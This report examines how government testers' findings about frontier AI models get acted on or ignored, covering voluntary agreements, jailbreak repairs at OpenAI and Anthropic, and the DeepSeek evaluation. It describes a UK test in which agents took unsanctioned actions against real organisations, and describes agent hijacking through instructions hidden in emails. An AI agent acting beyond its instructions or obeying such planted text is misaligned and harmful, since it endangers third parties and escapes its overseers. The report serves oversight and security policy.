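# What happens after government testing finds a dangerous capability or weakness in an AI model

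## What government testers find and what has to happen next

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They can write software, answer questions about chemistry or carry out long computer tasks with little help. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test these models for dangers to the public, often before release. Testers check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, whether its safeguards can be bypassed, and whether it acts outside its instructions. A documented result of this kind is called a finding. In the United States and the United Kingdom, no law requires developers to act on government testers' findings.

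### Who tests, and on what footing

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all the events covered here took place under the earlier name. According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists five developers that work with it: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some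 of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year and found that it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much bigger, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Rishi Sunak created it as the AI Safety Institute when he was prime minister. His government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute describes itself as a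 research organisation that tests leading models before and after launch and tells governments what it finds. In July 2026 the government announced the institute's move into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

That brought the institute closer to power. But it still lacks direct regulatory powers, as does CAISI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might slip out of human control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not order them to accept it.

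The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission has hired outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight, as The Irish Times reported in *‘You should freak out’* (2026). One of them is METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm.

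### Three kinds of finding

A capability finding shows that the model itself can do something dangerous, whatever its safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and The Star reports that AISI released its results six days after the announcement. A developer can seldom remove such a skill, because finding a flaw to exploit it is much the same work as finding it to repair it, and training away one ability tends to damage the other. The developer can still change who gets the model and how their use is monitored.

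A safeguard vulnerability is a weakness in the filters, training or monitoring that should stop misuse. Testers usually demonstrate one with a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a wide range of requests and narrow if it does not. The business magazine Raconteur reported on UK AISI tests of 22 models, in which 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts. Every model's safeguards failed at least once. The developer can repair a vulnerability by retraining a filter or adding a new one, without changing the model's useful skills. The repair needs a fresh test, since a filter that blocks the reported wording may miss the next variation on it.

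The third kind is an unauthorized action, meaning that the model did something outside its instructions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was running a routine cyber evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out steps on a computer by themselves. The institute disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, for a total of 19 such actions. They failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (2026). Retraining the model afterwards does not help the people and organisations it targeted. They need to hear about the actions so that they can check their own systems, and somebody has to keep the logs of what happened.

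Findings about a model's capabilities also affect how strong its safeguards need to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to relate the two. It proposes that each developer set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then pairs a measure of what the model can do (a key risk indicator) with a measure of how well the safeguards hold (a key control indicator). The tolerance and the capability together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards.

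As an invented example, suppose the developer's limit is a yearly risk of 10% and the model without safeguards would carry a risk of 20%. The safeguards then have to cut the risk by half. If a capability finding doubles the estimate to 40%, the same safeguards have to cut it by three quarters. If the estimate instead stays at 20% but a jailbreak shows that the safeguards cut the risk by only a quarter, the actual risk is 15%, and the developer is over its limit even though the model is no more capable. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. One reason is that testing only the safeguarded model doesn't separate the model's capability from the strength of its safeguards.

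Campos and colleagues say a developer should pause development if it cannot make the safeguards strong enough. They add that few mitigations exist for the most consequential risks, so in practice the main thing a developer can vary is the model's capability.

### Where testing stops

Risk management in aviation or nuclear power usually has four stages. In identification, practitioners look for sources of risk and how they could cause harm. In analysis, they estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm. In evaluation, they compare the estimate with criteria from an earlier planning stage to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In treatment, they act to address the risk.

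*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the last stage "mitigation" rather than "treatment" because treatment under ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. An organisation can therefore "treat" a finding and leave everyone as exposed as before.

Government testing covers identification and a good part of analysis. A tester can report how many times out of ten a model completes a given attack. Evaluation, the next step, requires someone to have decided how much risk is too much. In aviation the regulator decides this, and the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues, who cite this figure, think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, and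 in early 2025 they knew of no developer that had explicitly set one in this way. So testers often report a measurement without an agreed limit to compare it with. For treatment, the AI Security Institute develops and tests mitigations, but the developer decides whether to install them.

Even specialists pay little attention to how findings are handed over. Ziosi and colleagues review the open problems stage by stage but leave out communication, monitoring and reporting to keep the scope manageable. Those activities are how a finding gets from the person who made it to the person who can act on it.

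### The seven steps of response

One can break that stretch, from the finding to a safer model, into seven steps.

1. Receipt: the finding reaches someone who can act on it, with enough detail to reproduce the result.
2. Severity rating: someone decides how serious it is, preferably on a scale that existed before the finding did.
3. Escalation: the finding goes to a person with the authority to delay a release or restrict a model. An escalation path is a rule, fixed in advance, that says which findings go to which decision-maker and how fast.
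4. Containment: a temporary measure, such as restricted access, limits the harm while the developer prepares a fix.
5. Remediation: the developer corrects the weakness for good or, where it cannot remove a capability, puts a lasting limit on access.
6. Verification: someone other than those who made the fix tests whether it works.
7. Disclosure: those with a need to know learn of the finding. Depending on the case these are users, other developers with the same weakness, people whom the model's actions affected, or the public.

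The order of these steps can vary. When agents have escaped onto the internet, containing them comes before rating the incident. The AI Security Institute says it contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it. The details of a jailbreak should normally stay private until after verification, because publishing a weakness that is still open helps attackers. Victims of an unauthorized action need to be warned sooner than that.

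### The four marks of an enforceable procedure

A company can go through all seven steps voluntarily. Whether it is required to depends on four criteria.

- A duty to act: someone breaks a rule by doing nothing.
- A deadline: the duty falls due on a date or within a set number of hours or days.
- A named authority: a particular office decides whether the response is good enough.
- A consequence for failing to act, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

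A procedure with all four is enforceable. One that lacks even the duty is only a reporting channel, because whoever receives the finding is free to do nothing about it. Procedures can fall anywhere between the two. For example, a rule may require a developer to report an incident within days but not to repair the cause.

### Why a finding may change nothing

The argument for an enforceable procedure starts from the premise that a finding lowers risk only if it changes what someone does. That person need not work for the developer. For example, a bank that learns what a new model can do to its software can patch the software. If nobody acts, the risk stays the same, or rises slightly if the finding includes a working jailbreak and leaks.

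Government testers can rarely change the models they test. The developer controls the trained parameters, the filters and the customer accounts, while the tester has temporary access under an agreement. The July incident is a partial exception, since UK AISI was running the agents itself and could contain them, though it could not retrain the models. The problem is worse with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because even the developer cannot withdraw or update every copy. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

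Finally, a developer may not make the change without a duty or an incentive to do so. A fix takes engineers' time and can delay a launch, and a stricter filter turns away some legitimate users. Developers have no legal obligation to act on the findings. Transformer writes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has to listen to CAISI, and Raconteur describes UK AISI's findings as nonbinding.

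Testing can therefore yield accurate and alarming findings without reducing the risk. Nothing would stop developers from ignoring findings if they had neither a duty nor an incentive to act on them, but this doesn't show that they do. A critic can reply that publicity, customers and reputation already give them an incentive.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer, so these companies do publish unflattering results about their own products. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", among other things. Buyers can also add pressure. Raconteur advises firms in finance, healthcare and law to stop delegating security to trusted vendors and to test AI systems as they would any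 other high-risk infrastructure. Forcing developers to act might also backfire, since testers in both countries depend on access that developers grant voluntarily, and a developer that expects a penalty for every finding has a reason to show them less.

Still, each of these pressures depends on conditions that often are not met. Findings must be published to attract publicity, but in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The 22 models in the UK tests were anonymous, so the results could not damage a vendor's reputation or lose it a contract. Customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A hospital that buys an AI assistant worries much more about patient data than about whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Raconteur gives buyers sensible advice but no evidence that any of them has changed supplier because of a government test.

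UK AISI wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If nobody knows how to fix a problem, neither the law nor pressure from customers can get it fixed. The remaining option is to limit access, which costs a developer more revenue than any other response and is probably the one that concern for reputation alone is least likely to bring about.

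If concern for their reputation is enough to make developers fix the problems testers report, we would expect them to do so about as quickly without a legal duty as with one, and to let outsiders check the result. We would also expect slow or missing fixes mainly where the findings stayed secret or where the only remedy was to sell less of the model.

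## Weaknesses fixed by agreement: ChatGPT Agent and Claude in 2025

The clearest case of developers acting on government findings without being required to comes from the summer of 2025. On 12 September that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their testing with CAISI and UK AISI, including the weaknesses the testers found and what the companies did about them. The two institutes confirmed the work in short notices, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Neither notice contains figures, so nearly all the detail comes from the companies whose products had the weaknesses.

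### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites.

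CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections in the product. After further analysis, it found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

ChatGPT Agent is close to the easiest case for voluntary repair. Part of the problem was conventional software flaws, which OpenAI could fix centrally, and the people at risk were its own customers. The company would have had strong reasons to act quickly no matter who reported the flaws.

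UK AISI's work with OpenAI is a harder test of fixing weaknesses by agreement, because it concerned biological misuse, where the likely victims are strangers. From May 2025 the institute looked for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in July and August respectively. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering changes in the product, changes in how OpenAI enforces its usage policies, and further training of its classifiers, the separate models that flag harmful exchanges.

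According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks towards the end, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

### Claude

Anthropic's account is about its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that detects and blocks jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found some vulnerabilities before release and others after.

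Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the extensive access it gave the testers. They received models at every level of protection, from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each exchange. Anthropic gave them documentation of how the safeguards fit together and of vulnerabilities it already knew about.

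Anthropic lists five groups of findings. It says it patched the first, a set of weaknesses in early classifiers. The second was a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic restructured the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. Two more groups, which also relied on disguise, led to better detection. The last came from an automated system that the testers had built to turn weak jailbreaks into strong ones. It had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic said it was "using to improve our safeguards", without saying that it had fixed the weakness.

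The restructuring is probably the best evidence in either account that voluntary testing can lead to difficult changes. Blocking only the one reported attack would have been easier, and no office could have ordered Anthropic to do more. But Anthropic gives no dates for its repairs, so outsiders cannot tell how long a vulnerability found after release went unfixed.

### The two cases against the seven steps

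1. Receipt worked well. UK AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with the testers during critical phases. Other researchers have it harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that people outside have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such reports, are a partial answer. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have compared them to vulnerability disclosure in ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.
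2. On severity rating, OpenAI says it triaged UK AISI's reports, but neither company mentions a scale. The ChatGPT Agent flaws show how much can depend on this step. Had CAISI stopped at its first judgement, it would have passed on two harmless-looking bugs, and OpenAI would have had less reason to fix them in a day.
3. Neither company describes an escalation path. Engineers talked to engineers, which suits a bug that engineers can fix. Nothing in the accounts indicates which findings, if any, would have gone to someone able to delay the launch of GPT-5.
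4. Neither account mentions containment. A repair within one business day leaves little need for it. The vulnerabilities that testers found in Claude's safeguards after release are another matter, since users had the model throughout.
5. Remediation followed most of the findings the companies describe, in a form that each company chose.
6. Verification varied. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and UK AISI attacked again, which amounts to an outside retest. Anthropic kept supplying newer versions of its classifiers but reports no retest results. For the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reports no retest by CAISI at all, so the claim of a fix rests on OpenAI's word.
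7. For disclosure, the companies published on the same day and at a level of detail they judged safe. OpenAI does not mention telling affected users earlier, or warning other developers whose agents might have had similar flaws.

The testers' access to the models is the only part of this process that the public record shows the parties had put in writing beforehand. The companies may have had internal rules for the rest, but as far as an outsider can see, the speed of the repairs and the repeated testing depended on people who got on well and wanted the same result.

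### What the agreements commit anyone to

The American arrangements began in August 2024, when CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, these give the institute access to major new models before and after release and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but they did not have to act on it, since the memoranda are "non-legally binding agreements" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

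On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the renegotiated agreements as the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed, and it summarised the agreements in its announcements without reproducing them.

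The same announcement gives a figure of more than 40 completed evaluations, but NIST did not say how many of them found problems or how many of those problems the developers fixed.

The testers can share their results within government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through TRAINS, a task force of national-security specialists. MeriTalk reported that UK AISI also shared the results of its 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart, under a memorandum between the two institutes. NIST has not made public whether CAISI may publish a finding over a developer's objection, or warn a third party such as a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

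At least one British agreement is available in full, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, housed UK AISI at the time. Most of the document concerns public services and science. In the part on security, Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange information on their capabilities and emerging risks. The text contains no duty to fix what the institute finds and no deadline, and it does not settle who may publish results. The agreement runs for 36 months and is, in its own words, "voluntary, not legally binding".

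One clause also removes a possible incentive. It says that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in any competitive process, so the government cannot reward the company's cooperation with contracts. The clause is reasonable, because working with a safety tester should not be a way to win public money, but it means the company must have other reasons to act on a finding.

As part of the same partnership, UK AISI signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications, as described in UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. In May 2026, on the day CAISI announced its three new agreements, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

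### How well the repairs hold

Fixing the reported jailbreaks has not made any model immune to new ones. UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, a model answers forbidden requests about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Weaknesses have become harder to find, at least in some areas. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to get past the first system's safeguards. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, or roughly 40 times the effort. This is progress, but it doesn't measure what government testing achieved, because the institute compared two unnamed systems rather than one product before and after repair.

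The gains are also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had defended against biological misuse and largely neglected the rest. Open-weight models have gained much less, since anyone who downloads one can easily remove its safeguards.

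UK AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attack better. Using data from a public competition, it compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attacks. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies spend on defences. If so, strong safeguards depend largely on whether a developer chooses to invest in them, and making its next model more capable will not be enough.

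Davies says that each time the defenders made progress over two years, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. He expects this to continue and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A fix therefore needs retesting, and a voluntary arrangement cannot guarantee a retest. When UK AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 in 2026, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported.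 No law required anyone to complete this sixth step before the public could use the model.

The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's documentation, writes that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, that OpenAI mitigated the ones reported, and that UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

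### The argument for leaving it voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how much access the developers gave testers in 2025. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, let the testers read the internal reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so the testers could find in weeks what might otherwise have taken much longer or surfaced only in an actual attack. A law can require a company to open its systems, but it is much harder to make its engineers say where they think the weak points are, especially if each finding brings a penalty.

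I think this is a strong argument against penalising findings, but a weaker one against enforceable procedures.

A rule could penalise developers only for failing to deal with a weakness in time, not for having one. Companies would still have some reason not to reveal weaknesses, because each one they revealed would come with a deadline. It is unclear how much less candid this would make them, and the 2025 accounts don't provide an answer because neither company faced such a rule.

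Cooperation with testers also does not ensure good safeguards. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for less. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in the 2025 accounts, may lead because companies willing to spend heavily on safeguards get more out of testers' reports. Government testing alone is a less likely explanation, since Google DeepMind had also worked with UK AISI on model testing for years. A voluntary system cannot make the other companies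 spend more.

The successes of 2025 are also a selected sample, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to describe, and a company has little reason to publicize a warning it ignored. They could make every repair they reported while continuing to sell the product. Neither company described a finding that called for holding back a model or giving up a group of customers, the cases in which a developer's interests are most likely to conflict with the public's.

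Access depends on continued goodwill. If Google DeepMind disliked a finding, it could stop supplying unprotected models or internal documentation without breaking its memorandum with the British government, which binds neither side. Governments can also change their approach, as the renegotiation of CAISI's agreements showed. The working relationships that supported the one-day repair took more than a year to build, and either side could end them much faster.

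## Findings without a fix: the unpublished NIST exercise and the DeepSeek evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses in 2025 because government testers reported them to the companies and the companies were willing to act. Two other American cases lacked at least one of those conditions. In October 2024 NIST took part in a test of four companies' AI products, but the report on it was never published. In September 2025 CAISI published damaging results about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no testing agreement with CAISI.

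### The 2024 exercise

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In August 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, began recruiting volunteers to red-team office software in a joint project with NIST. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that anyone in the United States could enter the online first round and that companies could offer their own products as targets.

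*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of the exercise. The online round drew 457 people and was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The second round took place at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in late October, with testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers. Two teams tried to make each product misbehave in ways covered by six risk categories. They also had to judge how useful the categories were, because one aim of the exercise was to test NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI.

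The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, identifies the targets as Meta's language model Llama, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when the testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or offered guidance for cyberattacks.

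It is unclear what counted as one "way", since the same request in four languages could be one way or four. The Decoder doesn't explain the count, and Kennedy and colleagues call the results scientifically significant without giving a total. Even deciding whether a safeguard has failed takes judgement. In the separate ARIA pilot, annotators asked whether an application had violated its guardrails answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times, according to uncalibrated figures from NIST (2025).

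The 139 methods were probably not spread evenly over the four products. Synthesia says its system blocked every attempt to make an avatar of someone without their consent, and all but one of more than 75 attempts to create harmful videos. If Synthesia's own account is roughly right, nearly all of the 139 came from the other three products. The total shows that there was plenty to fix, but not how often an attack worked or which product was weakest.

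The exercise also reportedly showed that some categories in NIST's guide were too vague to be useful in practice. Synthesia's test illustrates this. It placed fake videos of real people under "Human-AI configuration", a heading for poor interactions between people and AI systems. That is a loose fit, and another tester could reasonably have chosen a different heading. Severity is hard to rate when testers may classify the same failure differently.

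### Why the report stayed unpublished

According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the authorities withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected resistance to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had shifted its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so these explanations come only from unnamed sources. A former NIST staffer said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, which suggests that the change of government was not the only reason the report went unpublished.

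NIST published other red-teaming results under the new administration. In November 2025 it released the ARIA pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven applications from five organisations. But the pilot used deliberately mild scenarios. Testers tried to get a chatbot to reveal the endings of television series, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, and the published scores identify the applications only by letter. The Arlington exercise involved real products and topics such as terrorism. NIST's page for the programme's documents, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists no report on the Arlington exercise.

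The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for much the same kind of testing. It also ordered changes to NIST's risk framework, including removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change". The Arlington testers had instead complained that the categories were vague.

### What reached the developers

Each company could have privately received the findings about its own product and fixed the weaknesses, even though the Arlington report was not published. After an earlier public red-teaming event, the White House (2023) said that the organisers would give the companies involved the data so that they could improve their models, with a full report to follow. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), giving feedback to developers was also one of ARIA's stated aims.

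Something like this happened at least once. Synthesia's head of security attended the exercise, and the company sent its moderation and engineering teams the one harmful video it had missed, which made a confusing claim about sunlight and cancer. Representatives of the developers were also there, and one tester, a humanities PhD who describes the event in the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, talked to engineers from Meta and other companies and to staff from NIST and the White House.

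It is unknown whether Meta, Cisco or Anote received a full list or repaired anything. Neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues mention a fix or a retest. Conversations at a conference are a poor substitute for a written report with enough detail to reproduce an attack.

Secrecy did keep the results from everyone else. Some attacks work on more than one model, and in a later red-teaming competition NIST found families of "universal" attacks that often transferred across models and scenarios. A developer who had never heard of the Arlington exercise had no particular reason to check how its own model responded to questions about terrorism in Telugu. Companies that had built products on Llama had even more reason to want the results.

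### The DeepSeek evaluation

Unlike the results of the NIST exercise, CAISI's findings on DeepSeek were published. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built itself.

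The first of its two main security findings concerns agent hijacking. An agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in one of them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. The announcement gives only the ratio, but a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email would also need to know the underlying rates. The ratio would be the same, for example, if the American rate were 1% and the DeepSeek rate 12%, or if they were 5% and 60%.

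When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement also compares the models on cost, performance and how often they repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The political purpose is a reason to treat the choice of comparisons with some care, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for presentation to explain.

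The results were also published late. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security opinion piece by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. By the time CAISI published its report, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

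### Why nobody could recall the models

With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's servers, so a single change reaches all users. This let OpenAI fix ChatGPT Agent within one business day. DeepSeek could have fixed its own online service the same way and trained a more secure successor. NIST's announcement does not mention sending DeepSeek the results, and no American agreement or law required the company to act on them.

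DeepSeek could not have repaired the copies that other people had downloaded, even if it had been willing to. A corrected version would be a new set of weights (the files that hold the trained parameters), and each user could choose whether to install it.

How much this matters depends on who the weakness harms. Hijacking harms the person running the agent, who has a reason to install a better version or keep the agent away from passwords. Open weights slow that repair because nobody can push it out to everyone, but they don't prevent it. With a jailbreak, the person running the model may be the one who wants the harmful answer, and that person will keep the old files. They may not even need a jailbreak if they strip out the model's refusals, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore describes its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily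 someone could misuse the model.

The same would apply to open-weight models from American companies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and the versions of Llama that Meta had released before the Arlington exercise.

### The later evaluations

CAISI later tested more Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the report on V4 Pro, covers capability and cost. It places the model about eight months behind the American frontier and finds it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It gives no results on hijacking or jailbreaks, even though these were the weaknesses found in DeepSeek's models in 2025. A buyer could therefore choose DeepSeek for its price without learning from the report whether the company had dealt with those problems.

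CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 examined security again, and the results were more mixed. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers so that it could test the model without involving the developer, Z.ai. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried succeeded, and the model seemed more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits and were not overtly malicious in their wording. Z.ai may have put more work into safeguards than DeepSeek had, but there is no evidence that the 2025 report prompted it to.

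The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came at a more useful moment. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, one without active defenders. For those four days Moonshot could still have strengthened the safeguards or kept the weights back, but the two institutes had no power to require either. (Both July reports came after the June 2026 halt to CAISI's publications, which evidently did not keep back assessments of Chinese models.)

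### What other people could do

When the developer will not or cannot act, a warning can still help the cloud providers and coding-tool companies through which many people use open-weight models. These companies can withdraw a model from their services, add filters or warn customers. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models of this kind, and it leaves the assessment of risk and safety to the customer.

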